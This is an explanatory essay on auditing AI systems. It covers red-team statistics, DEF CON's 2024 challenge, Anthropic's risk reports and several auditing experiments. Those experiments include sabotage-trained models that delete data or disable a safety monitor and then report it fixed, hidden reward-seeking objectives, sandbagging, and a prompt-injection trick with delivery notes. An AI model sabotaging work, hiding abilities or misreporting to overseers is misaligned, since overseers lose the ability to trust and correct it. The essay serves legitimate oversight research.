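Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result, one with no failures, provides about a model's failure rate. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model fails on 1% of prompts or 0.5%. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of a public set of harmful requests called AdvBench, is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But if the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so the tester learns almost nothing about which rate is correct.

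Kaur compared eight sets of tests against calculations like these. The sets were large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Suppose a model has one of two possible failure rates, one half the other. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not double the odds that the model has the lower one. For harms this rare, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The calculations assume independence, as the chatbot's interval does, so sets of prompts that closely resemble each other would provide weaker evidence.

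### Records, independence and follow-up

The shop could publish a few of the 2,994 conversations that went well, while a critic could publish only the six that didn't. Readers could not judge either selection without knowing how it was chosen. An auditor therefore records how the sample was chosen, which version of the chatbot produced it, every transcript and every grading decision. Brundage and colleagues want these records to be detailed enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the work and check the results.

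Records don't help much if the person making the judgements has a reason to be lenient. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a two-year field experiment with auditors who measured emissions from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. When Duflo and colleagues changed the system to reward accuracy, auditors reported more truthfully and the plants cut their pollution.

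The Gujarat auditors had a clear criterion, a measuring procedure and written reports, but their results were still badly wrong. AI audits may leave more room for leniency, because a grader often has to judge what a reply means, while a pollution auditor reads an instrument. In the chatbot example, passing two borderline replies could change the conclusion.

A red team may hand over its transcripts and let the reader decide how serious they are. An auditor has to draw a conclusion, such as "this version of the chatbot met the 0.5% limit in November, and the sample was too small to tell whether it met 0.1%". The interval expresses only sampling uncertainty, so the auditor should also state what else the conclusion depends on, for instance that the shop supplied a complete set of conversations. The more an auditor takes on trust, the lower the level of assurance the audit can offer. Auditors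 should be explicit about this because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, many people believe that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less.

An audit needs follow-up because both the system and the evidence change. If the shop's engineers fix the six failures, the auditor can rerun those conversations, but success would show only that the chatbot now handles those six. The auditor would need a new sample to see whether the overall failure rate had fallen. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when the company makes an important change. Similarly, certified organisations in information security already have to maintain their controls and correct weaknesses as conditions change. For AI, there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review.

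| Element | In ad hoc red-teaming | In an audit | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and scope | Testers follow whatever looks promising | The auditor names the version, settings, uses and exclusions | The results describe a different system, or readers assume that someone checked everything |
| Criteria | People decide what counts as a failure as they go | The auditor defines failure and sets a limit before testing | Someone adjusts the definition to suit the results |
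| Sampling plan | Testers look for failures wherever they expect them | The auditor draws cases that represent a stated kind of use | A count of failures passes for a failure rate |
| Evidence trail | Testers may keep only the striking examples | The auditor keeps every case and every judgement | Nobody can detect selective reporting or repeat the test |
| Independence | Testers may work for the team that built the system | The auditor has no stake in the result | Borderline cases go in the company's favour |
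| Conclusion | The team delivers a list of failures | The auditor says whether the system met each criterion, and how certain this is | Readers draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't support |
| Follow-up | The work may end with the exercise | The auditor checks the fixes and says when the conclusion expires | Old results lend support to a changed system |

### Adding structure at DEF CON

In 2024, AI Village tried to introduce several of these elements at its public red-teaming challenge at DEF CON. In its challenge the year before, contestants had scored points for single bad replies. *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explained that a developer can dismiss any single example because nobody expects a model to be right every time. Participants in 2024 would have to supply a representative set of examples that showed the model's statistical tendency to misbehave.

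Participants in DEF CON's challenge tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with the WildGuard safety filter. The criteria came from the model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. One claim in the card was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an account by research fellow Colin Shea-Blymyer. Behaviour outside the intent and scope described in the card counted as a flaw. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* explained that participants would earn a bounty if their report led to a change in the documentation.

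AI Village's *Rubric* told judges to consider whether a report showed a violation of the model card, whether published tests already covered the behaviour, and whether the participant had assembled a sound dataset. Participants had to state how many examples they had and explain how they had chosen them. The software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't hide failed attempts to produce bad behaviour.

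Over two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 from a $10,000 prize fund, according to *To Err is AI*. (DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* gives the organisers' figure as $7,850, paid to 48 people.) Judges sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the participant had given one example of a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic.

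The organisers had to change their rules halfway through. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* announced a tenfold rise in the main bounty, to $500, and a new $50 bounty for a single prompt that broke the model card's claims. Participants quickly claimed more than 20 of the smaller bounties, mostly with jailbreaks. The organisers then excluded jailbreaks from that tier, explaining that if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, a tester needs only about 100 guesses on average to find a failure. The change was sensible, but it meant that the same kind of report was judged under different rules on different days.

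Many of the hackers had never made a statistical argument about a model. In *GRT2 Review*, a participant named Farley describes asking the judges what a model card was, then resubmitting a report with nine more prompts and the percentage of wrong answers. A security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected individual jailbreaks, but later won two of the $500 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work.

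Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single submission by asking OLMo about laws that don't exist. When asked to summarise an invented Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", the model gave the bill a number and described its contents. Shea-Blymyer submitted eight such prompts, and the judges asked for 20. The successful report led to a warning in the model card about professional advice. Twenty prompts were enough to show that the error wasn't a chance result. Because they weren't a sample of the questions that people with legal problems ask, the report did not show how often OLMo would mislead such people, but the warning didn't require that figure.

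Judging the reports was hard. *To Err is AI* compares each one to a small scientific paper that needs review, and CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) says that the judges worked nonstop all weekend. They had to decide whether a reply was harmful when that depended on the user's intentions, or on which country's laws and customs applied. They also struggled to grade replies in Japanese and Korean, so the organisers began to require English, which made the grading more reliable but excluded failures in other languages.

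The organisers, who had planned the event in three months using four separate pieces of software, also discovered that they had not fully understood the system they were testing. WildGuard was supposed to guarantee a refusal when it detected a harmful request. In the version used at the event, it instead sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. Participants could not see this, and many of their reports directly or indirectly described its effects.

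The model card caused problems because it covered all common uses of a language model, and a participant can't show that a model violates its intended use unless the developer has specified that use. Sven Cattell, who leads AI Village, concluded in the *Almanack* that documentation for AI models is too fragmented, and the evaluations behind it too weak, for the public to red-team the models properly. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* adds that the 2024 organisers had trusted the evaluations behind the card and found that faulty ones could give false assurance. For the next event, the organisers planned to pay people for finding errors in the evaluations.

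The 2024 challenge had stated criteria and a full record, and the developers followed up immediately by updating the model card during the event. It still fell well short of an audit. The developer and its partners judged reports about the developer's own model, although independent experts were available to settle disputes. Participants chose what to test, and most tried to get past the filter, so they paid little attention to large parts of the card. Nobody was responsible for reaching an overall conclusion about the model. After the event, Shea-Blymyer thought red-teaming was "still very ad-hoc".

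### New dangers, box-ticking and cost

Fixed criteria can miss a danger that nobody anticipated. Suppose someone discovered that instructions hidden in an order's delivery notes make the shop's chatbot hand out discount codes. These conversations would pass, because the auditor's definition covers only false policies and other customers' information. The count would stay at six even if the trick became popular. Even Brundage and colleagues say that loosely structured red-teaming remains essential for this reason.

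Critics also worry that audits will turn into box-ticking, in which companies satisfy the wording of a criterion and ignore its purpose. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, people improve the measure without necessarily improving what it was meant to track. The shop could probably bring its failure rate below 0.1% by making the chatbot answer every question about refunds with "please contact our support team". The chatbot would no longer state any false policies, but it wouldn't help customers either.

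Brundage and colleagues see no simple way to remove this risk. Rigid standards encourage box-ticking and may take years to update, while AI changes within months. Flexible standards let companies shop around for an agreeable auditor and let auditors do less thorough work. Brundage and colleagues propose that the goals of an audit stay stable while auditors adapt their methods, and that auditors choose their own measurements instead of checking a company's. This would stop a company from choosing an easy test, but it would make the result depend more on the auditor's skill and honesty, and the Gujarat experiment shows how unreliable auditors can be when their incentives are wrong.

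Audits are also slow and expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest of their four levels of assurance would take several weeks to a few months and cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit at the next level might cost $1 million or more, and the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. A developer may update its model before the auditor finishes, and an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

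*Required Evaluations*, by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, summarises suggestions from a consultation for reducing some of the cost of audits. Contributors proposed sharing the work of developing standards, building on companies' internal checks, and limiting auditors to specific questions so that companies don't have to hand over all the underlying data. The last suggestion saves money by reducing what the auditor can find. One contributor also warned that if the market has any effect, it probably favours lax audits. A company that pays for its own audit has a reason to prefer a cheap and lenient one.

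### Red-teaming inside an audit

Supporters of auditing can answer the objection about new dangers by making red-teaming one of the auditor's procedures. Penetration testers at security companies already do something similar. They look for unexpected ways into a client's system and combine small weaknesses into serious attacks, instead of only checking the client against a list of requirements. Brundage and colleagues think adversarial testing should be a core part of any audit that deals with misuse or security.

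The shop's auditor could reserve a week for open-ended attacks on the chatbot. If the testers discovered the trick with delivery notes, the auditor could search the sample of 3,000 ordinary conversations to see whether customers were already running into the same failure, and add it to the criteria for the next audit.

Another reason the auditor needs a red team is that an average over ordinary conversations is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. In the original exercise, 0.5% of hostile conversations succeeded. If each attempt is independent, an attacker as skilled as the red team who tries 600 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A single success may be enough to do serious harm if it reveals customers' information. The shop could therefore be well within its limit for ordinary use and still be easy for a persistent attacker to exploit.

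Kaur's calculations suggest that a good red team can also provide evidence of safety with much less testing than a benchmark, provided that its attacks distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose a campaign of attacks would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, it provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts in a benchmark used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1%. But if it would succeed against 90% of both safe and unsafe systems, its failure provides no evidence of safety. These percentages are illustrative, and an auditor would rarely know the real ones, because measuring them would require a collection of systems already known to be safe or unsafe.

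Including red-teaming in an audit doesn't settle what should happen when the testers find something outside the agreed criteria. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors widen the scope during an audit, because some problems only become apparent after work begins. But criteria are fixed in advance to stop people from changing them after seeing the results. In practice, engineers may also be less open with a red team that works for an auditor, as Wood and Duggan warned.

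The auditor could get around the first difficulty by reporting the surprise separately, as a serious failure of unknown frequency. The report would describe the trick with the delivery notes and urge the shop to fix it. The shop could still truthfully advertise that its chatbot had met the 0.5% limit.

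## How do developers audit their own models?

Companies test their chatbots constantly, but most of those tests aren't audits. Engineers check that a chatbot answers quickly, finds the right customer order and doesn't crash. An internal auditor checks whether it meets standards that the company has committed to. The auditor works for the same company but ideally did not build the product. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) illustrates the difference with a power plant that runs reliably but pollutes its surroundings, a problem an engineer would miss by measuring only the electricity.

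A paper by Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, brought internal auditing, already routine in finance and aviation, to AI. At the time, outsiders carried out most audits of algorithms, usually after launch. Raji and colleagues wanted employees to audit a system before its launch, with access to the training data and early versions. The audit would be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and could end with the company abandoning the product.

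### Five stages

The framework has five stages, and each leaves documents that together form the audit report. The table applies them to the online shop's chatbot.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Clarify what the system is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment | They consider customers who lose money by relying on a false refund promise |
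| Mapping | Find out who built each part, interview them and start a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved; interview findings | They learn that the chatbot team and the database team each expected the other to check customers' identities |
| Artifact collection | Gather the documents that the builders should have written | Checklist; model card; datasheet describing the training data | They ask the supplier of the language model how it trained and tested it |
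| Testing | Try to cause the failures on the list, and rank them by likelihood and severity | Test results; risk chart | They try to obtain false promises and other customers' details |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and agree on fixes with the engineers | Plan for fixes; file of design decisions; summary report | They recommend that a person approve every refund until the chatbot passes a new test |

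The list of possible failures comes from safety engineering, where engineers call it a failure modes and effects analysis. They go through a design part by part, asking how each part could fail and what would happen next. In an AI audit, testers use the list to decide where to attack, and they add any new failures they find.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and its audit leads to more varied training data and a request for the customer's permission. The other wants software to identify children at risk of abuse, and its audit might end the project. Because neither audit took place, the examples explain the method without showing that it works. The paper also gives no standard for how good a result has to be, so if a system works less well for one group of people, the auditors still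 have to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

### From products to general-purpose models

The framework starts with a product's purpose. A shop can identify that purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't, because its customers use the same model to write software, summarise medical records and plan holidays. Some developers therefore start with the worst things a model could do or help someone do. They publish safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds (levels of ability that would make a model dangerous) and describe the protections needed at each threshold.

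The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers four dangers. A model might help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, help a well-funded team develop new ones, sabotage an organisation that relies on it, or automate research so effectively that technology advances dangerously fast. A model would cross the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled and automated research was a plausible cause.

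Raji and colleagues designed their audit to finish before launch, but a general-purpose model can be risky before any customer uses it. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 for its own research, model training and security before releasing it, according to the company's *Risk Report* (February 2026). A model used this way could, in principle, insert a flaw into its successor, so Anthropic's risk reports cover some models that it uses only internally.

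Anthropic produces two main kinds of document, system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies each new model. For example, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests of the model's abilities in weapons and AI research, and of the risk of misalignment, or acting on aims the developer didn't intend. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than its best existing model, which it had already assessed. A risk report appears every three to six months, covers the company's activities as a whole, and estimates how much risk remains once its protections are in place.

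It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed even a written threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so that it wouldn't have to rely on that judgement alone.

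### A review from inside the company

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low risk of the company's models taking actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic then asked its Alignment Stress-Testing team to criticise the argument. One of the people behind the report explains in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that this team had access to all the same information, checked the facts and reanalysed many of the results.

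The reviewers agreed with the overall rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. METR, an outside non-profit, did the same in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). After several rounds of revision, Anthropic substantially changed its list of threats. It also changed how it trained models so that their written reasoning would better reflect how they reached their answers, a change that an outside critic could only have recommended.

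This review was closer to an audit than most red-teaming is, because the reviewers started from a stated claim, examined the evidence for it and published a conclusion. But they could not have delayed the release of the models, which were already in use.

Microsoft's red team finds specific flaws for the product teams to fix, whereas Anthropic's reviewers judge a written argument about overall risk. A company could use both methods, since even a persuasive argument may overlook a simple flaw.

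Anthropic's ratings of the risk from its own models have risen. In February 2026, it called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In a later report on a more powerful model, Mythos Preview, it still rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. These ratings are judgements expressed in words, so outsiders can't check them as they could check a failure rate.

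### Who can delay a release?

Under Anthropic's policy, the company's experts draft the risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticisms then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans for developing and releasing models can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. The report needs their approval only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

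For each threshold, the policy describes the "strong argument" for safety that a developer should be able to make. It does not list test results that would automatically stop a release. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which protections will be enough. Leaving these open is reasonable because tests become outdated quickly, but it gives up much of the benefit of fixing criteria in advance. Anthropic's reviewers have no fixed limit to point to, like the shop auditor's 0.5%, so they have to persuade two executives that an argument is weak.

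Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold if the company lacks a strong argument that the model is safe, but only when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

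In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had no plans to release an internal model called Model 2, which Axios described as apparently more powerful than the company's best released model. The reason isn't known, so it is unclear whether an internal audit stopped the release. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that the model may be too specialised for general use, or that Anthropic may consider it too dangerous. Anthropic still planned to use Model 2 internally, so withholding it from customers would not remove the risk of sabotage inside the company.

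### Using AI to audit AI

Developers now use automated auditors for much of their testing. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An AI model turns it into a scenario and plays the user, and sometimes also simulates the computer system the target model is working on. After the conversation, which may last many turns, a model grades the transcript for various kinds of misbehaviour. The software then averages the scores and writes a summary.

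In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues measured how well Petri, Anthropic's version of such a tool, could find a dangerous model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and included two versions without this training. Petri tested all five with the settings Anthropic uses before a real release, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. Bowman, who does similar work in real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

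The automated auditor on its own exposed only one of the three saboteur models. When Bowman also read selected transcripts, the audit classified all five models correctly. In one transcript, the target model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It deleted the lists of suspicious behaviour that the monitor searched for, then reported that the monitor was working again.

Petri had graded nearly all the individual acts of sabotage correctly, but the average scores of the versions trained to sabotage didn't stand out, because even the two versions without that training misbehaved more than the Claude models on sale. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. If the comparison had been with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the automated auditor would have caught all three sabotage-trained versions without help.

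The perfect score is limited evidence because it comes from only three models. Even if they were a random sample of possible saboteurs, the calculation used for clean results puts the 95% upper bound on the share missed at about 63%. The three were also easy to catch because the researchers had not trained them to hide what they were doing. A model that recognised the test and behaved well until its release would be much harder to catch.

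### Dividing the work between people and AI

In the shopping-assistant experiment published in September 2026, Park and colleagues tested how to divide an audit between people and AI. AI tools suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports, while a person chose what to send and had the final say on each failure and report. Only people read the assistant's replies during the conversation and decided what to try next. Another AI tool then combined the reports for the company's specialists, who would decide which findings mattered.

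The 71 participants were students on a single course, and most had never done any red-teaming. Each spent 12 minutes attacking the assistant with the AI tools and 12 minutes without them. About half used the tools first.

| | Without AI tools | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attacks in total | 11 of 248 | 51 of 310 |
| Average number of attack strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
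| Attacks rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

With the tools, 30 students had a higher success rate and six had a lower one. The other 35 had no successes with or without them. More students also used the less obvious strategies when they had the tools, although the group as a whole had already tried every strategy without them.

The rise in the success rate is hard to interpret because the students judged their own attacks, and in the AI condition they could see the software's rating. The software flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 attacks, while students counted only 51 as successes, and some students complained that its ratings were exaggerated. Even so, they recorded the same type of failure as the software in 264 of those 275 cases. The tools may have led to better attacks, made students more willing to call an attack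 successful, or both. Park and colleagues suggest that experts who don't know which attacks involved AI should grade the conversations.

The students also submitted 150 of the 160 reports drafted by the software without changing a word. One admitted that with AI help, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". Giving a person the final say achieves little if that person approves almost everything. Bowman had to do more in the sabotage test, because the summary had missed two of the saboteurs and he could find them only by reading the transcripts.

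The researchers also showed the results to four specialists who evaluate AI for e-commerce. One said their team would escalate failures involving privacy or fairness however rare they were, while another ranked failures by severity before frequency. The specialists wanted to rerun a successful attack after a fix, and to know whether the software's attack methods were up to date. One worried that AI-written prompts tend towards the average, which would leave unusual failures untested. The auditing tools and the shopping assistant all used Gemini 2.5 models, so they may have shared some blind spots.

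### Judging your own work

An internal auditor can see unreleased models, training data and the unpublished parts of a risk report. The auditor can also question the engineers and start before the product is finished. But this access doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the right things.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against misuse for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to the models without these filters. A setting intended for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so there was no record of flagged conversations to review. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report nevertheless listed the filters among the company's current protections and rated the risk from known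 chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. An auditor could have discovered the gap by sending a forbidden request through every route into the model.

Errors in testing can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during evaluations, after an error in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. Mowshowitz points out that the models had unintended access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted a later review. That undermines the argument that the company's monitoring would probably catch a misbehaving model.

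Anthropic disclosed both problems itself, which counts in favour of its reports. But a company that examines its own conduct also decides how serious its failures are. In 2024, Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its policy. It had finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that all of these failures posed minimal risk, and it extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed work. A three-day delay hardly matters, but the company could also judge a more serious failure to be minor.

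Raji and colleagues warned that internal audits could turn into "reputation management", because the auditors share their employer's interests. The pressure can be direct. In one case from Ren and colleagues' interviews, a manager hinted that the testers should let the defenders win. Roles can also overlap. Bowman, the first author of the pilot risk report, also helps carry out the Anthropic pre-release audits that the report cited as evidence. This overlap makes a separate review more important, though it doesn't mean that the conclusions were wrong.

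Anthropic's policy provides some protection against these pressures. The company promises to show the full risk report to at least 200 employees, and staff can report violations anonymously, including to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were correct.

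## How much must an outside auditor be able to see?

An internal auditor can ask to see almost anything the company has, but an outside auditor sees only what the developer agrees to show, which may be little more than a customer sees. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) found in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that voluntary outside audits of the leading private models had relied mainly on black-box access, in which the auditor sends prompts and reads the replies.

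Developers have since given evaluators somewhat more access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that some recent evaluators could read a model's reasoning or had more time to work. But access still varies from one test to the next, and evaluators often can't verify what the company tells them.

### What each kind of access can show

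Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't carry out a serious cyberattack on its own. An auditor with black-box access gives the model a series of hacking tasks, and the model completes none of them. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have failed because the developer trained it to refuse such tasks, a separate filter blocked its answers, or the auditor gave it poor instructions.

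Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these reasoning traces can help an auditor distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability. A trace might contain a workable plan for entering the network, followed by a decision not to use it. Traces aren't a dependable record, though. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that models behave slightly differently depending on who appears to be asking, and tend to answer AI companies' employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned in their traces that they had recognised the person. In newer models this is no longer visible, Transluce's leader told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

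To find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed, the auditor needs a version without refusal training or active filters. Comparing it with the released version shows how much the safeguards achieve. Without this access, the auditor may not know which part of the system stopped an attack. Participants at DEF CON in 2024 had this problem because they couldn't see what the WildGuard filter was doing.

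Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out, even in a model without safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If a little fine-tuning made the developer's model good at hacking, the claim about cyberattacks would hold only for the model as sold. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves or download it.

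Some developers let auditors see the probability that a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, which helps them detect rare failures. If a reply to some prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of beginning with "Sure", an auditor who collects 3,000 replies has only a 3% chance of seeing one that does. An auditor who can see all the probabilities can read the 1 in 100,000 figure directly, although only for that prompt.

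Still deeper access includes a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. An auditor with both can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use them to search for attacks automatically.

Activations can also show what information a model has picked up. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor testing whether a model adjusts its answers to suit its users' politics. Even-handed replies are weak evidence that it doesn't, because other questions might get biased ones. The evidence would be stronger if a classifier trained on the model's activations couldn't tell whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative.

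Some of the evidence an auditor can use is outside the model. Training data can show whether the model learned from hacking manuals or had already seen the questions in a test. Records of past incidents show what has gone wrong in use. A developer's internal test results help an auditor concentrate on what the developer missed, and full reports make it harder for the developer to publish only the favourable runs. Interviews with staff can show whether they follow written procedures. Companies sometimes share much less. Charnock and colleagues note that in one case OpenAI gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

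Researchers classify these kinds of access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but not always in the same way. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the auditor's own examples as grey-box. Readers of an audit therefore need a list of what the auditor had access to, as well as the label.

They also need to know how long the auditor had. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. That is enough time to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also calls for adequate access. The code's examples include access to activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest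 safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue mainly that auditors who can't try every prompt have to guess which ones matter, and will probably miss a failure that depends on an unusual trigger. A clean result can't rule out such a failure.

Black-box results can also mislead. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. And a transcript of a failure shows little about its cause, which makes the failure harder to fix.

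*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends black-box access, treating it as the minimum for an informative audit because outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice. Black-box methods work whatever the system's internal design, and they carry less risk than deeper access. An auditor who studied only the weights might learn nothing about the filters around the model.

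This is compatible with what Casper and colleagues propose, since they would keep prompting and add other kinds of access. A harder objection is that Microsoft's red team found simple prompts often work as well as gradient-based attacks. But an auditor can't stop at one working prompt, as an attacker can, and has to judge how likely it is that others remain.

White-box access doesn't provide guarantees either. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to analyse all of a large model thoroughly. The value of the extra access therefore depends on what auditors can do with it, which several experiments have tested on models with known flaws.

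### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the software that graded its answers, including by exploiting the software's mistakes. They also trained it to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, examining activation patterns, and using unusual prompts to get the model to reveal what it had learned.

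The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but four teams are too few to settle it. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with less access. The teams may also have differed in skill. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show how much each contributed. The experiment does show that auditors can find a hidden objective without knowing in advance what to look for.

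### Finding models that hide their abilities

Auditors did much worse in a later contest. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that do worse on a test than they could, which would make a dangerous model look safe. One team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability in this way. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make an auditor suspicious. A second team had to tell the two groups apart.

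In the first phase, the auditing team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that were hiding an ability and wrongly flagging all three that were not. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both models that had been deliberately underperforming. But training sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

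Training access was therefore much more useful for finding out what a model can do than for finding out whether it had been hiding that ability. Knowing what the model can do may be enough to check the developer's claim about cyberattacks, but an auditor deciding whether to trust the model's other test results needs to know whether it had been hiding abilities.

Examining activations in the first phase correctly identified one of the models that were hiding an ability, but the honest models' odd habits also caused false alarms. Taylor and colleagues caution that one auditing team and a handful of models can't provide reliable error rates. Their opponents had also trained the models to deceive auditors, which may make them harder to catch than models that develop the problem by accident.

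### A larger test with an AI auditor

Contests between people are hard to repeat, because the auditors can't take part again once they know the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and the researchers had trained it not to confess. The agent worked on each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was right.

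With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. It did best, at 58.0%, with a tool that made the model continue raw text instead of answering a user. A second AI model supplied a wide variety of these texts. This is still a black-box method, because the agent saw only outputs.

No tool that used the models' internals did as well. Such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models whose concealment training had been more effective.

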